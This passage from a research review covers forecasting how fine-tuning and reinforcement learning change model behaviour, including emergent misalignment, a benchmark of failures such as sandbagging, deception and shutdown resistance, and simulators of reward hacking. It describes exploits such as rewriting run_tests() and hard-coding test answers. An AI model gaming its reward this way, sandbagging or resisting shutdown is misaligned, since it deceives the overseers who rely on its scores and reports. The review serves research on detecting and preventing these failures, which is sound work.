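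To predict what the data reward, the team ran a sparse autoencoder on both answers in every pair and grouped features that tend to occur together. They also sorted the pairs into groups by the concepts in the answers. For each group of pairs, they calculated how much more often each group of features appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compared this difference with that in the rest of the dataset.

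Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes in features matched the real ones with an R-squared of 0.9. Predictions of changes specific to certain kinds of prompts reached 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues think these predictions were less accurate because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The analysis also predicted that Dolci would weaken refusals of unsafe requests, and the trained model did get a lower safety score.

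Further experiments suggest that the features help identify causes. Training on Dolci makes the model use more bold text, emoji and tables. When the team lowered the reward for this formatting, or removed the relevant tokens from training, the formatting fell most of the way back to its earlier frequency, usually with little loss of accuracy.

These are the strongest results for predicting a dataset's effects from activations, but the high R-squared comes from prompts in Dolci itself. Predicting behavior on the kinds of prompts a model trained on is easier than predicting emergent misalignment, which appears on unrelated questions.

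### Does training follow existing directions?

All these methods assume that training moves the model along directions it already has. Nadaf tested this assumption for emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one in four unrelated fields, including code and sports, and found that they overlapped far more than random directions would. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

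*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites separate work by Soligo and others in which models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on a common direction for general misalignment. Together, these results make the assumption plausible for this failure. But removing the directions also prevented Nadaf's model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the result may be partly due to the intervention blocking learning. The experiment also used only one model.

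A forecaster may not be able to find the right direction in the starting model, even if it exists. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the usual prompts yield no working persona vector, perhaps because the model won't act out the trait. The researchers could recover such a direction by taking the vector from a related fine-tuned model. A forecaster who used only the starting model would have had no vector to compare the data with, and might have wrongly concluded that the model could not acquire the trait.

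The 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues produced cover eight behaviors and offer a harder test than a few hand-picked cases. Machine learning researchers who read a sample named a behavior that the data induced in 63% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The team found all the datasets using Qwen3-1.7B, yet 72% had the same side effect in all five other models they tried. This suggests that most of these effects don't depend on details of one model's weights, and that a forecaster might be able to measure gradients or activations in a small model instead of a large one.

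A forecast would be most useful for datasets whose side effects are hard to spot by reading, and these side effects transfer less reliably between models. When three language models read the data and all failed to identify the side effect, it transferred to every fine-tuned model for only 53% of datasets, compared with 84% when all three succeeded. Measurements from the starting model might help most with the hard-to-spot cases, but forecasters would still have to distinguish the effect of particular data from the effects of fine-tuning in general. Ye and colleagues found that 67% of the datasets in the sample they read made Qwen3-1.7B more likely to resist shutdown, whatever behavior the datasets were built for. They think this happened because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. Some side effects also failed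 to reappear when they repeated the fine-tuning.

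## Forecasters that learn from earlier fine-tuning runs

A developer who has fine-tuned a model hundreds of times has records of which datasets and settings led to which results. A forecaster can learn from these reference runs without a theory of how gradients or activations turn into behavior. This works well for predicting scores on ordinary tests, where researchers have records of over a thousand runs. There are fewer records for misbehavior, and the forecasts are less accurate, though still better than chance.

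### Which model will fine-tune best

The usual measure of a pretrained language model is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token on held-out text. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and also do better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity is still a useful guide among models of the same size. They trained 50 variants of a model with 1 billion weights for a further 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, the mixture of texts and the filtering. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. The variants form 1,225 pairs, and a good measure should pick the member of each pair that does better after fine-tuning. The shares of correct picks were:

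| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on passages cut from a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions, with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Predictions based on perplexity were wrong about two times in three, probably because some variants had been trained to fill in missing passages, which makes a model worse at predicting the next token but can help it in fine-tuning. Reversing the predictions would have made them right 62% to 67% of the time, about as good as the second row. But a forecaster would have needed results from earlier fine-tuning runs to know to reverse them. The classifier had such results, and Zeng and colleagues think it exploited the negative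 correlation.

On variants it had not learned from, the classifier's accuracy depended on how much the two models' results differed. It was near chance for the fifth of pairs with the most similar results and about 90% for the fifth with the most different ones. To be sure of including the best model, a developer would have had to fine-tune the top seven or eight. If the candidates were the 20 variants held out in each test, that is more than a third of them.

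### Adding a short trial run

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the score that an individual fine-tuning run will reach by applying boosted trees to 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and its perplexity under a reference model. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run with the proposed data and settings, and include measures of how smoothly the loss falls, how consistent the gradients are and how far the weights move. Because the method needs the first steps of training, it is closer to extrapolating a run in progress than to forecasting one that has not started.

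The team trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in more than 1,300 runs and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives results for 370 runs that the forecaster had not learned from. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the measured value.

| Basis of the prediction | Error, in points | Predictions within 3 points |
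|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the trial run's loss | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset descriptors only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run measurements only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Scores of smaller models (ProxyLM, an earlier method) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| Descriptors and trial run together | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The two sources clearly complement each other. Doubling the trial run to 200 steps hardly improved the predictions.

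Like the Small CNN Zoo, this collection contains many failed runs, which makes a high R-squared (here 0.99) easier to reach. The reported errors imply that the true scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Only 38% of the test runs scored above 55%, and one run the team examined scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the task was therefore recognizing runs that had badly damaged the model.

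The forecaster was less reliable for rare outcomes. If a developer completed only the runs predicted to score at least 55%, they would save 58% of the compute and keep 94.5% of the runs that scored that high. Almost every selected run would reach 55%. With a threshold of 70%, only 2.9% of runs passed, but the forecaster selected 8.8%, and the published figures imply that nearly three quarters of those fell short.

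Luo and colleagues also fitted separate forecasters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 400 runs, and Qwen2-0.5B, using 450. The errors were higher, at 5.02 and 3.75 points respectively. The researchers warn that a forecaster fitted to one model may need new reference runs before it works on another, and that TuneAhead is not a safety filter.

### How much a trial run can reveal

Three of the same researchers then asked how long a trial run should be. In Luo, Wang and Tang's *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026), the final score $R$ is a random quantity. Let $I_c$ be what a forecaster knows after $c$ steps, and $I_\infty$ what it would know after observing all of training. The lowest average squared error that any forecaster can reach is

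$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]$$

A longer trial run can remove the uncertainty in the second term but not in the first, which the three attribute to causes such as noisy labels and a poor match between data and model. Taken literally, though, the first term should be small, because anyone who has observed all of training has the final weights and can test them. It can be large only if the test is noisy or the forecaster records just a summary of training, such as the loss curve.

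For training that has settled near a solution, they derive that the removable part shrinks no faster than a power law, $Kc^{-\alpha}$. If it shrinks at exactly that rate and each step costs as much as $\kappa$ units of squared error, the best length for the trial run is

$$c^* = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose $K$ is 400 and $\kappa$ is 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, the best trial lasts 200 steps and leaves a removable variance of 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it lasts about 737 steps and leaves about 15. Slow tasks therefore need longer trials, and forecasts for them remain less certain.

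To measure these rates, the team did 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each task and trial length. Uncertainty fell quickly for sentiment classification, where the data and the starting model nearly determine the result. It fell slowly for arithmetic word problems, where training can plateau for a long time, and it stayed high for tasks with noisy labels. Nobody has made the same measurement for misalignment. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment fell only after the model had learned most of its task, which suggests that misalignment can resemble the arithmetic case, where short trials predict the result poorly.

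Nearly all these tests used runs that had already finished. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) committed to a forecast while the target run was still going. They used TabPFN, a model trained on synthetic tables to predict one column from the others, and gave it records of training runs as rows. The target was the Marin Hero Run, the pretraining of an open model with about 535 billion weights. On August 25, 2026, they predicted its later loss from four smaller runs and five measurements taken in the first 3.84% of training.

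TabPFN's average error on the next 14 measurements was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the Marin project's own formula, which extrapolates from the smaller runs. All 14 fell within the forecast's 90% interval. Without the five measurements from the start of the target run, TabPFN's error was 0.079, so its advantage depended on them. The last of the 14 came at 14.6% of training, so most of the forecast has not been checked. The forecast is also only of loss, and a model's behavior can change without a visible change in loss.

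### A benchmark for misbehavior

Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench to test forecasts of misbehavior from supervised fine-tuning. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, and 16 failure modes, including deception, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, sandbagging and sycophancy (favoring agreement with the user over accuracy). Ten datasets each demonstrate one failure in one field, such as sycophancy in business advice. GPT-4o wrote the answers for these, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the failure but would probably get past a safety reviewer. Six datasets contain ordinary questions with verified answers. The other 16 come from two real collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and in most of them bad examples make up 10% to 50% of the data.

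To measure a failure mode, the team asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. Each question has four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one sycophancy question, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the misaligned answer praises the user's instinct.

A failure counts as having emerged only if the increase in misaligned answers meets two conditions. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the rate on each question before and after fine-tuning, must find a significant increase at the 5% level. The average increase must also exceed

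$$\tau = \mu + k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets caused in the same model. The team chose $k$ for each model so that, on average, at most 5% of held-out harmless results would pass the threshold. If harmless training raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $k$ were 2, the increase would have to exceed 0.8 points.

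This rule separates the effect of the data from ordinary drift, but it can label very small changes as failures. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of the failures that emerged involved an increase of less than one percentage point. A high forecast probability therefore means a detectable change is likely, not that the model will behave badly often. The small cases don't seem to inflate the results, since accuracy rose slightly when the team required an increase of at least two points.

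The forecasters learned from 2,336 cases involving the 12 weaker models and 20 datasets. The test had 426 cases, each combining one of the five strongest models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with one of nine datasets not used in fitting. This imitates an overseer using records from older models to judge a stronger one on new data. But the 426 cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, because each run provides up to 16 cases, one per failure mode. Results from the same run are likely to be correlated, so the test provides less evidence than 426 independent cases would.

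### Four signals and a logistic regression

The best forecaster combines four signals, all available before fine-tuning:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | how often this failure emerged in the reference runs | +0.96 |
| Specific push | how coherently the data teach this failure | −0.50 |
| Strongest push | the highest such score for any of the 16 failures | +2.40 |
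| Starting rate | how often the target model already picks the misaligned answers | −0.19 |

The two middle signals come from reading the data. GPT-5 explores the dataset with search and sampling tools, typically looking at 100 to 200 examples, and writes a report of at most 200 words on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and some raw examples to score each failure mode from 0 to 100. The team averages five such scores.

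A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a signal's weight and $z_i$ is its value, measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four signals are average, $p$ is 12%. If both scores from reading the data are one standard deviation above average, the right side becomes −1.97 − 0.50 + 2.40 = −0.07, and $p$ rises to 48%.

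The negative weight on the specific push is an artifact of including two nearly identical signals (correlation 0.97), so it is not evidence that teaching a failure directly makes it less likely. Removing the specific push left the forecasts just as accurate. The strongest push correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that a dataset induced.

Chen and colleagues also tried more flexible predictors, including boosted trees and a small neural network. On new datasets with familiar models, some of these reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the logistic regression. On the stronger models, the flexible predictors did worse, scoring 0.74 to 0.77 compared with 0.79 for the logistic regression. They had apparently fitted details of the weaker models that did not apply to the stronger ones.

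### How accurate the forecasts were

On the test set, the logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. Always giving the failure rate of the reference runs, 24.6%, would have produced a Brier score of about 0.174, so the forecaster removed a little under a quarter of that error. In 200 other random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The alternatives did worse:

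| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals in its prompt | 0.785 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on outcomes of the reference runs | 0.682 |
| Frontier models with only a prompt | 0.48–0.65 |
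| The target model forecasting itself | 0.448 |

The prompted frontier models saw 100 of the training examples, but none did as well as a table of how often each failure usually emerges. With the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the logistic regression, but its probabilities were poor, with a Brier score (0.206) worse than that of always predicting the base rate. The comparison may be partly unfair to the prompted models, because they received the rule for emergence in words but not the numerical thresholds, whereas the logistic regression learned from labels that reflect those thresholds.

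In a pre-registered survey, human experts also failed to predict emergent misalignment, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

Despite its high score, the base rate can't help anyone choose between datasets, because it gives every dataset the same probability for a given failure. When the team compared only cases with the same failure mode, the base rate's AUROC was 0.5. Adding the starting rate raised this to 0.70, and adding the scores from reading the data raised it to 0.79. This last improvement is the main evidence that the method works for screening datasets.

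Its main weakness is that it uses very little information about the target model. Three of the four signals are the same for every model, and the fourth has a small weight that is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the similarity of cases from the same dataset. Chen and colleagues describe the method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In their breakdown of the training outcomes, datasets accounted for 33% of the variation, models for 19% and failure modes for 8%. The remaining 40% combined noise with differences in how particular models react to particular data, and this forecaster can barely detect those differences.

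Signals from inside the model might help, and Wang and colleagues' method of injecting a dataset's average activation is one candidate. However, it requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for proprietary models such as GPT-4.1. The nearest substitute that requires only the model's answers is the starting rate, which had an AUROC of 0.410 on its own.

### Using the forecasts to filter data

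If a forecast identifies what is wrong with a dataset, a developer could remove the responsible examples before training. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the forecast and the reasoning behind it to a classifier used to select which examples to drop. In a labeled mixture of half harmless and half sycophantic or sandbagging examples, the forecast helped the classifier find more of the bad ones, but it still found only 21% of the sandbagging examples, up from 2% without the forecast.

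They then filtered 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, which removed 244. As a control, they also removed 244 conversations at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes and counting decreases as zero:

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 | 4.08 |
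| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 points | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misaligned answers in all three models, but random removal reduced them more for GPT-4.1. For Qwen3.5-4B, removing random conversations doubled the effect of fine-tuning, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between runs. Ordinary UltraChat data may also contain too little harmful material for a fair test. When the team replaced 10% of it with sycophantic examples, forecast-based filtering cut the rise by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron-3 Super.

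The benefit of filtering did not show up in open-ended audits. The team used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores how concerning its behavior is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns each, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82, compared with 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions is well within the margin of error. In audits of 10 turns, the filtered version scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

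Given this result, the forecasts' AUROC of 0.801 may not carry over to what a model does in a long conversation, because every label in the benchmark comes from multiple-choice answers.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Instead of a probability, a forecaster could produce the answers that the fine-tuned model would give. Putting some of the training examples in the starting model's prompt is an obvious way to try this, but it often fails where it matters most. Emergent misalignment, for example, appears after fine-tuning on bad examples but not after merely reading them in a prompt. Tianyi Qiu and others, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, therefore trained a model to close this gap:

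1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad advice in one domain, such as careers.
2. Ask the copy questions from another domain, such as finance, and record its answers.
3. Put some of the career examples in the original model's prompt, ask it the finance questions, and train it to give the copy's answers.

At first, the original model might decline to give unethical financial advice, while its fine-tuned copy says to put everything into the stock market. After training on many pairs of domains, the original model should be able to predict a new dataset's effects from a few examples in its prompt, without anyone fine-tuning a copy on that dataset.

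The team used 100 domains of advice and set aside half for testing. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each of the other 50 and paired each copy with questions from each of those domains, which gave 2,500 training pairs from only 50 copies. Another language model rated how evil the predicted and actual answers were, from 0 to 100. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the predictions were closer to the truth than those of the untrained model with the same examples in its prompt. They also beat two baselines that used real answers from fine-tuned copies, one ignoring which domain the copy had trained on and the other ignoring which domain the question came from.

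With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base, the trained model did worse than these baselines. The baseline that ignored the copy's training domain was almost perfect, so the choice of domain hardly affected the copies' answers. This left almost nothing to predict, so the failure is weak evidence against the method.

The success at 4 billion weights has a similar limitation. Once someone has seen that training a model on bad advice in a few domains makes it give bad advice in others, predicting the same for further domains is easy. Qwen3-14B also made good predictions on questions about tastes and habits, but people could have guessed many of those links too. For instance, a model trained to say its dream job is being an artist also says it handles stress with creative activities.

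A useful forecaster must predict effects that people don't foresee, and the project did not test this. The team tried and failed to produce such effects in models of up to 14 billion weights, including nine cases that others had reported in larger models. The closest they came to a test was training a model to answer questions about places with names such as Danzig, the former German name of a Polish city. They then asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive. The fine-tuned model named Poland as the victim and Germany as the aggressor. The model without fine-tuning, given the examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia, and the trained predictor named Belgium and Montenegro.

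### Two results on self-prediction

Differences in training and task could explain why this project seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.448 for models forecasting themselves. The models in Chen and colleagues' test had no practice, and each had to state the probability of a statistical result about itself from a description of the dataset. Qiu's model had learned from thousands of pairs of domains and only had to answer questions. The 0.448 is also not clearly below chance, because with 95 failures among 426 cases, the standard error is about 0.03, and the clustering of cases within runs makes it larger.

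Neither result shows that a model has special knowledge of its own future behavior. Chen and colleagues note that the models forecasting themselves were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may simply have been worse at forecasting. In their experiment with Inkling, training on past outcomes improved predictions about other models from 0.553 to 0.682, which required no self-knowledge. Qiu's model may have benefited in the same way. Training a different model on the same recorded answers would help settle whether it did, since equally accurate predictions would mean that self-knowledge was unnecessary.

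Another complication is that training a model to predict itself changes the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports this for models that learned to predict their own tendency to agree with statements. Gemma barely changed, but Llama changed so much that its predictions partly described the model as it was before this training. On another test, the training made each model more typical, so even a predictor that used only the average behavior of other models became more accurate. An overseer can manage this problem by using a separate copy as the predictor and leaving the model due for fine-tuning unchanged. The problem matters more for anyone who takes accurate self-prediction as evidence of introspection.

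### Named failures, small datasets and supervised training

To use the forecaster from AlignmentForecastBench, someone first has to define a specific failure, write 200 questions for it and record how often it emerged in earlier runs. Without that base rate, the AUROC falls from 0.797 to 0.655 (both figures are from a version fitted on slightly less data). Chen and colleagues suggest using the strongest-push signal as a general warning for failures that nobody has defined, and testing it by hiding some failure modes during fitting, but they have not yet done so. Qiu's approach is more flexible because it can predict answers to any question, but someone still has to think of the questions that would expose the problem.

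The datasets are also small, and their problems are easy to spot. Reading 150 of 1,000 examples will usually reveal a pattern that affects a tenth of them. In a dataset of a million examples where one in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 150 would contain no harmful example 86% of the time. The search tools would help only if the auditor knew what to search for. GPT-5 had also confirmed that every example in the ten targeted datasets visibly showed the targeted failure. The benchmark has no data like the number lists in subliminal learning, where reading the examples would not reveal the problem.

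The benchmark used one set of training settings for each model, and the logistic regression takes none of them as input, so it would give the same probability for two runs that differ only in learning rate. Yet in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with GPT-4o, a lower rate removed most of the misalignment. TuneAhead captures the effect of settings through its trial run but predicts only test scores. A natural next step would be to combine the two, using a short trial run to give the alignment forecaster the information it lacks about the target model. More cases from the existing datasets would probably add little, since accuracy leveled off at about 1,000 training cases. New datasets might help more, because the forecaster was trained on only 20.

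All these forecasters also assume supervised fine-tuning, where the complete dataset exists before training starts. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, so a forecaster has to predict which behaviors the model will try and which of them the reward will favor.

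## Predicting reward hacking before and during reinforcement learning

Two methods from 2026 forecast reward hacking in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. SimHack (October) simulates a run before it starts, and PRIME (June) tests checkpoints during the run.

### How training amplifies a rare exploit

In SimHack's environment, a model might make 16 attempts at a problem it can't solve honestly. Suppose 15 compile but fail the tests, earning 0.5 points each, and one rewrites run_tests() and earns 3.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the hack a score of +3.87 and every other attempt −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the hack. Once half the attempts are hacks, hacks score +1 and the rest −1. Once all of them are hacks, every score is zero and the update stops reinforcing hacking.

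A rare exploit has to occur during training before training can reinforce it. If it occurs in one attempt in 1,000, a training step with 256 attempts has a 23% chance of including it, and a step with 1,024 attempts has a 64% chance. This is probably why Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a very small experiment on how much rarity matters. The company's researchers asked a language model with 1 billion weights for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word that the prompt never mentioned. They repeated this with different words:

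| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100, and its frequency was still rising. All the starting percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the three rarest words appeared only one, two and three times, so the figures in the lower half of the table are rough. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe holds for any exploit a developer could find by ordinary sampling. It is slightly too broad, since an exploit with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear in a run of this size.

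In the standard theory, training that maximizes reward while staying close to the starting model follows the formula given earlier, which multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio of hacks to correct solutions never changes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, examined why real training departs from this. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others many problems shared the same one.

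Sharing matters because all the problems train the same weights. Each problem that accepts the wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. In the simplest version of their derivation, the wrong answer $h$ gains on the correct answer $g$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(g)} \approx \kappa\, p_h\,(u - V)$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the influence between problems, $p_h$ the probability of the wrong answer, $u$ the share of problems that accept it, and $V$ the share of all answers that the checker currently accepts. A wrong answer that works on 60% of problems gains ground while the pass rate is 40% and loses ground once the pass rate reaches 80%. One that works everywhere keeps gaining until everything passes.

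The experiment showed an effect in the same direction. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16.0% when a single wrong answer worked on all 64. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below 12.8%, so amplification is not certain at that learning rate. At three times the learning rate, it occurred in all ten runs. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate weights, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

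This may explain why rewriting run_tests() spreads so well. The same few lines work on every programming problem, while a correct algorithm usually solves only one.

### Simulators of training

SimHack descends from simulators that predict loss. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, modeled the loss on one test example as

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the batch of training examples at step $t$. Each training example has two fitted numbers, one that contributes to the factor $\alpha$ and one that contributes to $\beta$. If two examples each halve the loss, a loss of 100 falls to 50 and then to 25. The second example removes less because the first has already taught the model much of the same thing, which a method that gives every example a fixed influence can't represent.

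Guu and colleagues fitted the simulator on 20 fine-tuning runs of a model with 3 billion weights and tested it on ten others. On two reasoning tasks, its predictions of final losses had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the actual losses, compared with 0.47 and 0.03 for a method based on gradients. With another model and full fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.38 to 0.57. The simulator can't predict the effect of a training example that was absent from the earlier runs, because it has no fitted numbers for that example. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, removed this limit by computing the numbers from the text of the examples. They fitted their version to records from over 350 runs.

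Both simulators need the complete list of training examples in advance, but a simulator of reinforcement learning has to generate the examples as it runs.

### SimHack step by step

SimHack represents a model with billions of weights by three probabilities per problem: that an attempt will be correct, that it will be a hack, and that it will be anything else. A forecast takes five steps:

1. Sample the starting model many times on every problem (1,024 times in the main experiments) and label each attempt. A correct solution that comes with a rigged run_tests() counts as a hack.
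2. Take the problems that the training recipe schedules next and draw random outcomes for each, usually 16, from its current probabilities.
3. Score each outcome against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use these scores to shift the log-odds of correct and hacking attempts on every problem, including problems outside the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again with new random draws. A hundred simulations give a distribution of onset times.

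The shifts in step 4 have the same form as the equation in Simfluence. If $s$ is the total shift in one of these log-odds since training began, then, leaving out a smoothing term, the next step changes it to

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + \eta\,(a\,s + b)$$

$\eta$ follows the learning rate, $a$ strengthens or weakens earlier shifts, and $b$ adds a new shift. Both $a$ and $b$ depend on the outcomes just drawn. A full table of how each behavior on each of the 992 problems affects every other would need almost 4 million entries. SimHack instead fits short vectors for each problem, some for its influence and others for its response, and calculates the effects from dot products between them. The fit maximizes the probability of the behavior that Deng and colleagues recorded at each step of the reference runs.

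If 30% of attempts at a problem are correct, 2% are hacks and 68% are something else, the log-odds of hacking relative to "something else" are $\log(0.02/0.68) = -3.53$. Adding 2 to these log-odds multiplies hacking's share by $e^2$, or 7.39, raising it from 2 to 14.8. Dividing 30, 14.8 and 68 by their sum gives 26.6% correct, 13.1% hacking and 60.3% other. A second shift of the same size raises hacking to 52.7%, so hacking takes over suddenly even though its log-odds rise steadily, as in the earlier example. The timing depends partly on luck, since at a hacking rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of containing no hacks.

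### How well the simulations matched real runs

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. The runs produced more than 19.3 million attempts. All but 20 of the runs used the run_tests() loophole. In those 20, the prompt showed example tests, and a model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers.

For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same random order of problems, and predicted eight recipes for the 4B model. These differed in problem order, learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. Hacking onset was the first step at which at least half the attempts were hacks. Each target recipe also had ten real runs. The team repeatedly split these in half, using five to check the forecasts and the other five as a rival forecast:

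| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack's simulations predicted the onset of reward hacking better than five real training runs did because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. The median of five runs is therefore unreliable, while a hundred simulations average out this variation. The comparison shows that SimHack's own errors were small relative to that variation. Fifty real runs would presumably predict onset better than SimHack.

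A cautious developer might care more about the early-onset estimate, the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached onset, than about the median. SimHack had hardly any advantage over the real runs on this estimate, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This is probably because neither the real runs nor the simulated ones reached onset, and runs that never reach it count as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

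The team then used SimHack to choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained the model on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of honest correct solutions before hacking began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across the eight orders, simulated and real onset had a rank correlation of 0.79.

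This result is useful, but it doesn't isolate the simulator's contribution, because people had designed all four winning orders to delay hacking. Training on some of the designs that SimHack rejected would have shown how much the simulator helped. A delay helps only if the developer stops the run or fixes the loophole before hacking takes over.

Putting the easiest problems first, a common practice, was one of the worst orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then pile up at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. Prime Intellect's experiments fit this explanation. The researchers rewarded the model for following a list of writing rules and also for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any credit for them, which it almost never did, the word reached half the responses after 38 steps. When the model could earn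 partial credit on seven rules and improve gradually, this took 77 steps. Making the rules trivially easy also sped up hacking, to 47 steps, because every response then earned the same credit for the rules and only the hidden word changed the reward.

### Why the initial hacking rate misleads

In the forest stories, where only the rewarded word varied, the initial rate predicted the order of takeover well. Deng and colleagues compared models and recipes that differed in other ways, and found that a model with a higher initial rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same starting model could also reach onset early or late depending on the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts.

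An average rate also doesn't show how hacks are distributed across problems. A rate of 1% could mean that the model hacks one time in 100 on every problem, or every time on one problem in 100. In the second case, all 16 attempts at that problem earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no learning signal. SimHack can distinguish the two cases because it tracks each problem separately.

A behavior that starts out rare can overtake a more common one. In the environment with visible example tests, wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. SimHack can rank problems by how strongly a hack on one encourages hacking on the others. The top-ranked attempt returned stored answers for three specific grid sizes and zero for everything else.

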